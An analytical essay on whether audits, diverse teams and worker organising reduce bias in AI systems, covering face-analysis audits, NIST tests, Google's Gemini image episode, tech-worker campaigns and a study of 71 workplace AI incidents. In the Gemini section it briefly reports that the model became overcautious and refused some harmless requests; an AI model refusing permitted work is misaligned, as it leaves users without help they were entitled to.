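Bias that falls after an audit might have fallen anyway. To estimate the audit's effect, researchers usually subtract the improvement at similar companies that weren't audited. They can't do this for face analysis, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in May 2017. Microsoft's gap fell by 19.3 points. If Amazon's gap had been 31 points all along, the audit could explain most of Microsoft's improvement. If Amazon's gap had fallen from 45 points to 31 without an audit, ordinary progress could explain 14 of Microsoft's 19.3 points.

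The timing can also mislead. IBM needed only 66 days to release its new version, so it may have started work before it heard from the auditors. An audit that names several competitors at once also brings press coverage, worried customers and rivalry, and the histories don't show how much each contributed.

A more serious problem for judging the effect of diversity is that biases fixed before launch leave no public record. If an engineer notices that an unreleased face-analysis program fails on people like her, and her manager agrees to fix it, there is no biased product to audit or report on. The published cases therefore probably leave out the best results of diverse teams, as well as biases that nobody ever found. The evidence for audits is much better than the evidence for diverse teams, but it would be a mistake to conclude from Gender Shades and the hospital algorithm that audits work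 and diverse teams don't.

### Who notices a problem, and who decides what to build

The histories contain some evidence in favour of diversity. Buolamwini and Gebru are both Black women, and Buolamwini has said that she took up the subject after face-detection software failed to see her until she put on a white mask. As with the airport scanners, people whom a system treated badly found a fault that its makers had missed or ignored, but they weren't on the teams that built the products.

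Research on patents is stronger evidence that who does technical work affects its results, because it covers many thousands of cases. Rembrand Koning, writing in The Conversation, describes how he and two colleagues used a text-labelling program to sort 441,504 US medical patents by whether they focused on women's or men's health. Inventions by all-female teams were 35 per cent more likely to benefit women's health than those by all-male teams, according to IESE, the business school where one of the researchers works. Koning and his colleagues estimate that if men and women had been equally represented among inventors from 1976 to 2010, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women.

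The pattern also holds within narrow areas of medicine such as atrial flutter, a heart-rhythm disorder, so women's choice to work on women's diseases doesn't fully explain it. Koning adds that female inventors are more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently. This finding is the most relevant to algorithmic bias because an engineer does something similar when she checks a model's error rates for each group.

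An earlier paper by the same researchers suggests that this effect of diversity depends on women's roles in the team. In *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020) found that when women's share of the inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points, but only where women led the teams. More women in supporting roles made no difference. The researchers conclude that women must hold positions of power for their gender to affect what gets invented.

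This supports the view that diversity matters through authority, which the programmers in Cowgill and colleagues' study did not have, but it is indirect evidence about AI. The patents show what people chose to invent, but nobody measured whether the inventions worked equally well for both sexes. The women who led these teams may also have differed from other inventors in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

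### Face recognition and the developer's country

If a team's make-up affects its systems, software from different countries should have different biases. Data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can test this. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

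These programs decide whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are and reports a match if the score passes a fixed threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. A program trained on few East Asian faces may give different East Asian people similar lists, which leads to more false positives.

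False-positive rates differed most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. In its summary, NIST likewise reports no dramatic difference between Asian and white faces for some algorithms developed in Asia.

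Researchers had seen signs of this in 2011. For *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings that most security uses require, the Western combination recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, and the East Asian combination did the reverse.

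The results differ by developer's country, but this doesn't prove that engineers build software that works for people like themselves, because a Chinese company usually differs from an American one in several ways. Most of its engineers are Chinese, and so are most of the faces in the photographs it can easily obtain. Its customers will complain first about errors on Chinese faces, so it also has a commercial reason to reduce them. To separate the engineers' effect from that of the data, a researcher would need Chinese and American teams to train algorithms on the same photographs. Grother and colleagues could not do this, because developers submitted finished algorithms and didn't have to disclose their training data. They treat a developer's location as a proxy for the faces in that data, and they say they did not analyse causes.

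Data is the more likely explanation. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks newer results, lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of false positives. Cowgill and colleagues varied the data and the programmers separately in an experiment and found that the data mattered most.

Two other results count against a simple link between who develops an algorithm and which faces it recognises accurately. Most algorithms produced between two and five times as many false positives for women as for men, wherever they were developed. In searches of a large database, algorithms from some developers, including Idemia of France, Toshiba of Japan and RealNetworks of the United States, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Companies with very different workforces had therefore solved much the same problem. NIST notes that the most equitable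 algorithms were also among the most accurate.

Testing alone may not lead other developers to reduce bias. NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms figures for each demographic group since 2017, but Grother and colleagues note that developers' main incentive in the tests was to reduce false negatives overall. They planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers to equalise false-positive rates. NIST's current tables include the ratio between each algorithm's error rates for its worst and best groups.

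### Gemini's images

Google's Gemini image generator is a counterexample to some critics' argument that diversity programmes never change what a company's technology does. In February 2024 Google launched a feature that made pictures of people, and users soon found that it put racially diverse people into historical scenes where they didn't belong, including pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after the launch.

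Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google wanted the tool to work well for users around the world, so it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may want to see such a range. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes him as saying that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

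A product decision therefore changed the pictures. In its account, Google doesn't mention who worked on Gemini, and it didn't need to hire or dismiss anyone to produce the effect or stop it. The remedies it promised, which Michigan Public (2024) quotes, included new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing, but not a change in recruitment.

Google's account doesn't establish who asked for the tuning, so employees who cared about diversity may have had a part in it. If so, they would have affected the pictures by setting a goal for the product, not just by being on the staff. The critics should make the narrower claim that hiring targets and staff training may not change a model's outputs, but a diversity goal built into its design can change them a lot.

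Whether the tuning made Gemini less biased depends on the request. A request for a picture of "a doctor" has no single right answer, and showing only white men would leave out most doctors. But the tuning made pictures of German soldiers in 1943 less historically accurate. Google seems to have applied one rule to both kinds of request. Testing historical requests before the launch would have exposed the fault, regardless of who ran the tests.

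### The federal order against ideological bias

The Gemini episode gave an example to people with the opposite complaint, that diversity agendas put bias into AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Without naming Google, it describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes the changes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy.

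The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires historical accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers on purpose, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives DEI as an example of such an ideology. Vendors can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model. The order does not regulate sales to other customers.

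The order's supporters and the people who want AI companies to correct for bias both think that a company's goals can change its models' answers. They disagree about which answers are biased, and the order provides no test to settle this. An instruction that stops a model from always drawing doctors as white men could count as a correction or as ideology, so a cautious vendor might remove it, and the gap it was meant to close could return. But if vendors disclose their instructions, outsiders will find it easier to spot another rule as crude as Gemini's.

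Trump's order can't have caused much of the drop in political bias that OpenAI reported in October 2025. The company said its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for political bias than its earlier models, on about 500 questions covering 100 topics. It wrote the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers. GPT-5 had come out on 7 August, 15 days after Trump signed the order, and companies take months to train and test a model of that size.

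## Case histories and archives of worker organising

The companies that narrowed the error gap in their face-analysis software did so after an outside audit, with no known pressure from their own staff. But employees have organised over many other decisions about technology, and several of their campaigns succeeded. Whether any of those campaigns made a system less biased depends on what the company conceded.

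### What the archive contains

Much of the evidence comes from *Collective Action in Tech* (Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, 2020), an online archive built by former technology workers, union organisers and a sociologist. They set out to document every collective action by workers at companies whose core business is information technology. To find these actions, they searched a news database for articles in which a word such as "employee" or "contract" appeared within 25 words of one such as "petition", "strike" or "boycott". Members of the public contributed about 5 per cent of the entries.

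Boag and colleagues took the entries up to the end of 2021 tagged "ethics", which left 139 of about 500. Some entries described more than one action, such as a letter and a strike, so the final count was 150 actions. They sorted these by method, using the political scientist Gene Sharp's 1973 list of 198 kinds of nonviolent action. At least one of them coded each action, and they discussed doubtful cases together.

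Open letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150 actions. There were also 13 assemblies of protest or support, 11 protest strikes and 9 new institutions such as unions. Most of Sharp's other methods appeared at most a few times. His list left out lawsuits because he was mainly interested in what people can achieve by withdrawing their labour or cooperation.

The sample leans heavily towards office workers at companies that the English-language press covers. The full archive has 1.7 entries tagged "white collar" for every one tagged "blue collar". The ethics tag appears on 49.8 per cent of the white-collar entries but only 8.6 per cent of the blue-collar ones, so there are about ten white-collar ethics entries for every blue-collar one. A warehouse worker's objection to the software that sets her pace may be a complaint about AI, but an archivist could easily file it under working conditions.

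More seriously, nobody systematically coded whether the actions worked. Each entry covers a single action, often as a newspaper described it that week, so a concession that came two years later may be missing. Many entries also omit the number of participants. Boag and colleagues chose three successful campaigns for their longest case studies, which is a good way to learn how campaigns win but can't show how often they do.

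Even the recorded outcomes can be unclear. In March 2021 several YouTube employees asked the company to take down a music video they considered racist towards Asian Americans. In its review of the year, Collective Action in Tech, which runs the archive, counted the video's removal as a success for the workers. But according to the archive's entry, YouTube declined the request, and newspapers reported in early April that the video was gone. The entry doesn't record who removed it or why.

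The archive's total has hardly changed since Boag and colleagues used it. A copy from March 2023 lists 506 actions, the latest from April 2022. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), last modified in July 2026, gives the same total and marks the project as "put to rest". The project's review of 2021 counted 69 actions in the United States, fewer than in 2019, and a record 12 new unions.

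*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) counts protests at Google and Microsoft reported in US newspapers up to 2025. From an initial 11,859 articles, it identifies 153 actions, including individual acts such as resigning or leaking documents. Pay, benefits and employment status prompted 43 of them, diversity or identity 24, Palestine and opposition to war 22, and sexual harassment 15. That leaves about a third for every other cause, so algorithmic bias can't have been a common reason to protest at either company.

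The best-known campaigns are also unrepresentative. Anonymous and Chau, in *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, matched 477 of the archive's actions to discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with software engineers. Ten of those actions attracted 47 per cent of the comments. All ten took place in the United States, and nine involved mainly white-collar workers. Nearly every campaign that people cite as proof that organising changes AI also took place in the United States and involved mainly white-collar workers.

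### The pledge against a Muslim registry

In November 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, said he "would certainly implement" a database of Muslims in the United States. After he won the election a year later, his transition team suggested reviving a Bush-era registration programme that had applied to visitors from 25 countries, 24 of which had Muslim majorities.

In December 2016, more than 50 IBM engineers published a letter asking the company to let employees refuse work on government contracts that violated civil liberties. The same month, workers from many companies launched a pledge at neveragain.tech not to help build databases that would target people by religion or national origin, which gathered 2,843 signatures. Twitter had been the only large technology company to publicly reject such a registry, but after the pledge Facebook, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Uber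 and several others did so too.

The first Trump administration never built the registry. Boag and colleagues count this as a success for the pledge, and the pledge probably did get companies to commit themselves. It is much less clear that it stopped the policy. The outgoing Obama administration scrapped the rules behind the old registration programme that same December, and the new administration turned to travel bans, which needed no new database. The companies also gave up very little, since no government agency had offered them a contract.

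The campaign left only public statements, which the companies are free to abandon. Nobody can say whether the campaign reduced bias, because the system it opposed didn't exist.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a team, known as Project Maven, to expand its use of machine learning more quickly, and Google agreed to build software to interpret drone video. The contract was worth only $9 million, but many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion.

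When employees learned of the contract, about 4,000 of them signed a petition asking Google to cancel it and to promise never to build technology for war. In April 2018 executives debated some of the employees who wrote the petition in front of the staff, but the dispute continued. Nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates computers holding government data from all others. Google needed it to compete for secure government work.

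In June 2018 Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later it published its AI principles, which ruled out developing AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

Employees can claim more credit for this result than for any other in the archive's well-known cases. Their demand was specific, Google met most of it within months, and no law or lawsuit was pressing the company to do so. Press coverage helped, but the protest had caused much of it. The role of the nine engineers is less certain. Boag and colleagues cite reporting that the air gap wasn't very difficult to build, so Google could have given the job to someone else. If so, the nine had power only because the company didn't want to alienate them.

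The concession lasted less than seven years, until Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, hoping to stop the company from supplying AI for military use (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). The employees who organised in 2018 changed what Google sold for several years, but nobody reported any change in the drone software's accuracy for any group of people.

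### Amazon and face recognition

Amazon's halt on selling facial recognition software to police is the case most closely related to algorithmic bias, since one complaint about the software was that it made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. It is also the case with the most possible causes other than worker organising.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Academic researchers warn that police use unregulated face recognition that can cover over 100 million Americans |
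| February 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru publish *Gender Shades* |
| May 2018 | The American Civil Liberties Union and a coalition of 48 civil-rights groups ask Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments |
| June 2018 | About 500 Amazon employees ask the company to stop selling face recognition to police |
| July 2019 | A group of Amazon employees repeats some of the letter's other demands in an internal email |
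| June 2020 | After the murder of George Floyd, tens of millions of people protest; IBM leaves the market and Amazon suspends police sales for a year |
| May 2021 | Amazon extends the suspension indefinitely |

The employees' letter cited the civil-rights groups' findings, so it was already part of a wider campaign. Amazon kept selling to the police for two years after receiving the letter, then stopped within weeks of the start of the protests. Amazon might well have acted in June 2020 without the letter, but it is hard to believe that it would have done so without the protests.

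Events at other companies support the same conclusion. IBM moved first and went furthest, and the archive has no entry for a protest by IBM staff in the seven months before its announcement. Hundreds of Microsoft employees wrote to their executives on 8 June 2020, asking them among other things to cancel contracts with the police, and Microsoft suspended police sales of face recognition three days later. More than 1,650 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling technology to police forces, but only on 22 June, after its competitors had acted. Companies with very different levels of staff pressure did much the same thing in the same week, which suggests a common external cause.

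The Amazon letter also demanded that the company stop providing computing services to Palantir and other firms that helped Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that deports people. Amazon still hadn't complied a year later, so the second group wrote its email. Employees, audits and eventually a mass movement supported the letter's demand about face recognition, and the company met it.

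Boag and colleagues argue, more generously, that years of research and activism had prepared a response, so that suspending sales was the "safe" option when the protests came. That is plausible, but the credit would then belong to the whole coalition, and there is no way to separate the employees' share.

The suspension is only a company policy, and Amazon could resume sales without breaking any federal law. It also did not change the software's error rates.

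### The Google walkout and the Glitch contract

The Google walkout of November 2018 followed press reports that the company had given large payments to executives accused of sexual harassment. The participants wanted an end to forced arbitration, more openness about harassment cases and a representative for employees. Full-time staff won an end to forced arbitration the following February. Google also published an internal report on its harassment cases.

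The concession on arbitration became more secure in March 2022, when a federal law allowed anyone in the United States who alleges sexual harassment at work to go to court, whatever arbitration agreement they have signed. Employees continued to make other complaints. In April 2021 more than 2,000 of them at Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed a petition asking it to stop protecting harassers. According to an open letter that month, people who had been harassed still had to work with those responsible, or even report to them.

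In March 2020, workers at Glitch, a small company whose software helped people build web applications, won recognition for their union after 90 per cent of them had backed it. In February 2021 they signed a contract that the union called the first for white-collar technology workers in the United States. Under the contract, Glitch could dismiss people only for "just cause" and had to give laid-off workers priority if it filled their jobs again. The workers didn't ask for higher wages, because they were already relatively well paid and the pandemic had hurt the company.

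A union contract is easier to enforce than a set of principles, but Glitch's lasted only 11 months. Fastly, a larger company, bought Glitch in 2022, and Glitch stopped hosting users' applications in July 2025. Boag and colleagues quote a description of the contract as an effort to hold companies accountable for what they build, but the terms that Tan and Nedzhvetskaya record are all about employment.

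Some workers have pursued diversity goals by organising. In April 2021 the unions at two podcast companies owned by Spotify agreed a three-year contract that included guarantees on diversity in hiring. At Change.org, a petition website, organising began partly because an employee thought the company was using its staff's racial identities to advertise its commitment to diversity. The workers who joined wanted a say in how the company's diversity programmes worked.

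### Staff networks as a base for protest

Google's LGBT staff network, known as the Gayglers, shows how a corporate diversity programme can help the company's critics. In 2021 Google had 16 employee resource groups with about 35,000 members, a quarter of its workforce. Such groups are useful to organisers because their members already know and trust one another and have a way to communicate. Boag and colleagues point out that labour organisers try to work through existing relationships instead of building new ones.

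The Gayglers' 2019 petition on YouTube's moderation came soon after YouTube decided to leave up videos in which a popular commentator mocked a gay journalist. Google warned employees that protesting against the company while marching in its official Pride contingent would break its code of conduct.

Boag and colleagues don't record a concession. YouTube tightened its harassment rules that December to ban malicious insults based on traits such as race or sexual orientation, but the journalist, the press and many YouTube users had also been demanding this. Even if the petition helped, the result was a new rule about what people could post. Nobody has published a comparison of how often YouTube wrongly removed LGBTQ people's videos and other people's before and after the change, which would be needed to tell whether moderation became less biased.

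Staff networks at other companies have also pressed their employers to act. In October 2021 Netflix's network for transgender employees organised a walkout over a comedy special by Dave Chappelle. It asked for more trans and non-binary executives and for discussions about potentially harmful content, but it didn't ask Netflix to withdraw the show. In May that year nearly a thousand Apple employees signed a letter from the Apple Muslim Association asking the company to support Palestinians.

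A network that depends on the company's recognition has weaknesses as a base for organising. Netflix dismissed a leader of its trans network, saying it suspected a leak of confidential information. At Google, some Jewish employees started their own group because they didn't feel able to express anti-Zionist views in the official one. Contractors often can't join official networks. Phares Lee, a trans man who worked for a Google contractor, could join Google's networks only after a union petition. In *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power*, Anway doubts that informal groups can keep influencing products unless their members are better protected from retaliation.

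### The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, so finding bias was part of their job. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the prejudice these models can absorb from their training data. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google would tell her who had reviewed it and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also emailed a list for women in Google's AI research group, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and calling its diversity programmes a waste of time. In December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately, saying it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says she never resigned and was fired.

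Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, said the team had submitted the paper without waiting for internal review. He also said the paper ignored too much recent research on how to reduce the models' bias and energy use. The second objection is scientific, and the authors could have answered it in a revised draft, but it doesn't explain why Google wouldn't name the reviewers.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used a script to search her own work account for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked the account in January 2021, saying that Mitchell had taken thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts, and dismissed her in February after a five-week investigation. These accusations differ from those against Gebru, and a company might dismiss someone for copying files whatever their opinions. But within three months Google had removed both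 leaders of its AI ethics team.

In response to Gebru's departure from Google, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 other people signed a letter supporting her. Her former team asked Google to reinstate her at a higher level, and two engineers resigned. The leading academic conference on algorithmic fairness, which Gebru had helped to found, suspended Google's sponsorship. In May 2021, three groups that support under-represented researchers, including Black in AI, ended their sponsorship from Google.

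Google didn't reinstate Gebru or Mitchell. After an internal investigation, Dean promised to change how the company handled some departures and reviewed research on sensitive topics. Google would also report its progress on diversity goals to Alphabet's board every quarter. The protest over the freedom to study bias therefore led, in part, to more diversity reporting. Google dropped its diversity hiring targets in 2025. Gebru founded an independent research institute in December 2021, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

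The case is evidence about management's authority more than about organising. Gebru had already helped to greatly reduce measured bias through the *Gender Shades* audit. At Google she had a title, a team and thousands of supportive colleagues, but management could still decide whether her work appeared under the company's name.

### Fewer concessions since 2018

In 2017 and 2018, companies sometimes gave in when only 1 to 3 per cent of their staff protested. Boag and colleagues think executives hadn't yet learned how much harm an open letter could do, and later found they could wait for the bad press to pass. Abdalla adds that companies have retaliated more often and have written contracts that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. Neither study measured how the success rate changed, but the later cases fit the explanation.

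In 2019 hundreds of employees at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, asked the company to drop a contract with ICE, and more than 700 outside developers supported them. The contract was worth about $200,000, a trivial sum for Microsoft, yet GitHub kept it. McAlevey's rule that expensive concessions require more power can explain this only if "expensive" covers more than lost revenue. A company that gives up one government customer may worry about offending others or encouraging more petitions. Hootsuite, a much smaller company, dropped an ICE contract in September 2020, but it faced public criticism from its customers as well as its staff.

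Workers responded by trying to organise in more durable ways. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) describes a move from open letters, which people can organise quickly, to union drives, which take much longer. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in their statistical study *Unlikely Organizers* that when technology workers protested over social issues, labour activism at the same company became more likely six months to a year later. They suggest that protesting together creates solidarity, while conflict with management convinces workers that they need protection.

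A campaign that begins with a company's products can turn into one about dismissals and pay. This may be good for the workers, but it makes a reduction in bias less likely. Anway hopes that unions will give employees a lasting say in product decisions. That is possible, but the Glitch contract suggests that protecting jobs comes first.

### What the campaigns changed

Sorting the outcomes by type shows how little they have to do with measured bias.

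| Campaign | Main concession | Type of outcome | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry pledge | Companies publicly refused to help | Rule | End of the old registration programme |
| Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles | Contract; rule | Press coverage |
| Amazon letter | Police sales suspended | Sale | Audits, civil-rights groups, mass protests |
| Google walkout | No forced arbitration for full-time staff | Working conditions | Press reports on harassment |
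| YouTube petition | None recorded; harassment rules changed later | Rule, if anything | Users, journalists |
| Glitch union | Protection from unfair dismissal | Working conditions | None known |
| Gebru and Mitchell protests | New procedures for research and departures | Rule; working conditions | Academics, members of Congress |

None of the seven produced a documented fall in a system's measured bias. That isn't surprising, because none of them asked for one.

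To show that organising reduced bias, a case would need a test of the system, a demand from workers, a change to the system and a second test. No published case seems to have all four. Companies rarely publish error rates for each group, so a campaign could have succeeded without leaving proof, but supporters of organising can't cite such a success unless someone finds evidence of it.

Three campaigns came closer than the famous ones to reducing algorithmic bias. In one, people who broadcast on Twitch, a video-streaming site, protested in August 2021 about "hate raids", in which floods of abusive messages hit streamers who were Black, queer or female. Twitch fixed a weakness in its chat filters and promised better tools. The protest changed an automated system that was failing some groups, but the streamers weren't Twitch's employees, and no published test shows how much less abuse got through.

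The second case involved Deliveroo riders in Italy. The company's software gave each rider a reliability score, and riders with higher scores got preference for certain shifts. Riders sued with the support of CGIL, an Italian union, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna found the system discriminatory because it treated all cancellations alike, which put riders with good reasons for missing a shift, such as illness, at a disadvantage. Deliveroo said it had already stopped using the system, so there was no corrected version to test.

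In June 2021, Facebook employees circulated a petition about the removal of Palestinian posts, calling for an outside audit of how the company moderated Arab and Muslim content. That September, Facebook's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews its moderation, recommended an independent review. The consultancy that carried it out reported a year later that the company had wrongly removed Arabic posts more often than Hebrew ones, relative to the number of users. The employees may have helped bring about the review, but the board's recommendation is the more direct cause. The review measured the difference only once, so it can't show whether the gap later narrowed.

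## When workers got AI harms fixed: a comparison of 71 incidents

The archives of collective action record what workers did but seldom what resulted. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) instead starts with incidents in which AI harmed workers, then records how the workers responded, if at all, and whether the employer fixed the problem. Workers did not respond to some of these harms, so the study can compare acting with staying silent.

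### Which incidents count, and what counts as a fix

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures run by a non-profit group. At least two of three coders reviewed each of its 577 incidents. They kept the 71 from 2008 to 2023 in which a worker's own employer or platform caused the harm. This rule excludes, for example, a self-driving car that hits a city bus and injures the bus driver. Of the 71 incidents, 49 were in the United States.

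"Worker" here is a broad term that covers gig workers, contractors and people who depend on a platform to sell what they make, such as authors on Amazon or developers on Apple's App Store.

An incident counts as fixed if the employer repaired the system, stopped using it or compensated the people it harmed. If the coders found no evidence of a fix, even after looking for later articles and court records, they assumed the incident hadn't been fixed. They had reason to be strict about promises. After a *New York Times* report, Starbucks said it would stop making staff lock up late at night and reopen the next morning, but later reporting found that it hadn't.

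This definition covers much more than a fall in measured bias. Under it, an incident counts as fixed when the company pays the victims of a biased system, even if it leaves the system unchanged.

The study sorts harms by what the software was doing:

- **Algorithmic labour:** software does a person's job and causes harm in doing it. MSN's software chose a photograph for a news article and picked the wrong mixed-race person.
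- **Algorithmic management:** software directs or assesses workers. Deliveroo's reliability scores for its riders are an example.
- **Algorithmic recommendation:** a platform's software promotes, demotes or removes what people offer on it. YouTube took down a livestreamed conference that had broken none of its rules.
- **Data misuse:** software collects data in a harmful way. There were only three such incidents, too few to analyse.

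### Power resource theory

A single worker usually needs the job more than the employer needs the worker. According to power resource theory, workers can make up for this by drawing on several kinds of collective power. Structural power comes from their position in the economy, for instance from having a scarce skill. Associational power comes from joining together in a union or a profession. Institutional power comes from laws, courts and regulators, and societal power comes from public support. On this theory, whether an employer fixes a harm depends on how much power the workers can use, not just on how bad the harm is.

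Nedzhvetskaya and Tan asked three yes-or-no questions about each incident. Did the harm fall within the expertise of the worker's profession? Did the worker have labour market power, meaning a job that was protected by licences or special training, or that paid more than average? Did the harmed workers or their colleagues respond by protesting together, suing or going to a regulator, campaigning in the media, or complaining inside the company?

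### How qualitative comparative analysis works

Seventy-one incidents are too few for an ordinary statistical model with many variables, so the study uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome. The researcher lists every combination in a truth table and counts how often the outcome occurred with each. Here is an invented example with 20 incidents, 12 of which ended in a fix.

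| Labour market power? | Worker response? | Incidents | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Yes | No | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| No | Yes | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| No | No | 6 | 2 | 33% |

The researcher then sets a cut-off, say 75 per cent, and keeps the rows that reach it, here the top two. These rows differ only in whether workers responded, so the researcher drops that condition, leaving "labour market power". Eight of the nine incidents with labour market power ended in a fix, so its consistency is 8/9, or 89 per cent. Those eight are two-thirds of all 12 fixes, so its coverage is 67 per cent.

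The method works with small numbers, but luck can still change the result. If one fewer incident in the second row had ended in a fix, that row would have scored 60 per cent and missed the cut-off. The result would then have been "labour market power and a worker response", a very different conclusion.

### What went with a fix

The study reports percentages and lists the incidents behind them, from which the counts below follow. Some incidents appear in more than one row.

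| Type of harm | Workers' power and response | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Labour market power, any response | 6 of 7 |
| Management | Expertise and labour market power, internal complaint | 3 of 3 |
| Management | No expertise, legal action | 7 of 9 |
| Management | No expertise, collective action | 2 of 3 |
| Labour | Expertise and labour market power, no response | 5 of 7 |
| Labour | Neither, no response | 3 of 5 |
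| Labour | Expertise, media campaign | 2 of 3 |
| Labour | Neither, legal action | 2 of 3 |
| Recommendation | Neither, any response | 3 of 4 |
| Recommendation | No labour market power, internal complaint | 4 of 4 |
| Recommendation | No labour market power, media campaign | 2 of 4 |

The best evidence that workers' action matters comes from algorithmic management. Employers fixed the problem in six of the seven incidents where hard-to-replace workers responded in some way. Workers' expertise made no difference in these incidents. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan suggest that knowing a job well doesn't help workers much against software that scores them by a hidden formula.

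Where software replaced human labour, whether workers responded made no clear difference to whether harms were fixed. Employers often fixed these harms without pressure from workers, perhaps because the mistakes were public and embarrassing. The study concludes that power mattered most here, because when workers did nothing, 71 per cent of harms were fixed for powerful workers (five of seven) and 60 per cent for powerless ones (three of five). But one fewer fix among the powerful would have lowered their rate to 57 per cent, below that of the powerless.

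The platform cases do not fit power resource theory well. People with no labour market power complained internally four times and got a fix every time. In several platform incidents, the software had removed or flagged material that company policy allowed. Management had no reason to defend such mistakes, so the people complaining needed little power.

### Stanford's vaccine algorithm

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, were selected. Many residents regularly treated Covid patients. Some doses went to higher-ranking doctors who were less likely to catch the virus from patients, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical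 Residents* (2020).

The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on the night of 17 December. The next morning more than 200 residents and fellows protested, and Stanford apologised the same day. Within a week it had a new method for allocating vaccines that gave more weight to contact with Covid patients (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020).

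Of the well-documented cases, this one comes closest to workers correcting a biased system. An algorithm systematically disadvantaged one group, the group explained what the algorithm failed to account for, and the employer changed the criteria within days. The protest very probably caused the change, since little else happened between the two except press coverage of the protest.

It was also an unusually easy case to win. Stanford's leaders agreed almost at once that the result was wrong, and the hospital gave up little by moving doses from one employee to another. It also depended on the residents to treat patients during the pandemic. An engineer who asks a company to delay a profitable product because it misreads strangers' faces has none of these advantages.

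### The Houston teachers' lawsuit

Houston's school district hired the software company SAS Institute in 2011 to help score its teachers. The system compared pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results, and attributed the difference to the teacher. Soon after introducing it, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. SAS treated the formula as a trade secret, so a teacher couldn't find out whether an error had lowered her score. According to Education Week (2017), the method also put some groups at risk of lower scores, including teachers whose pupils were still learning English.

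The teachers' union and several of its members sued in 2014. In May 2017 a federal court allowed them to pursue the claim that secret scores denied teachers a fair procedure. Its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) notes that no court in that region had previously dealt with the use of private algorithms to dismiss teachers. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss any teacher based on a score that the teacher couldn't independently test or challenge, according to a union press release that Ravitch (2017) reproduces. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

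The order of events weakens the case as proof that legal action works. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 96*, so the ruling can't have caused the withdrawal. The lawsuit may have caused it, since it had been running for two years by then. The settlement also made it harder for the district to go back.

The district abandoned the scoring system without making the scores less biased. Because the formula stayed secret, nobody established how biased the scores were against teachers of English learners.

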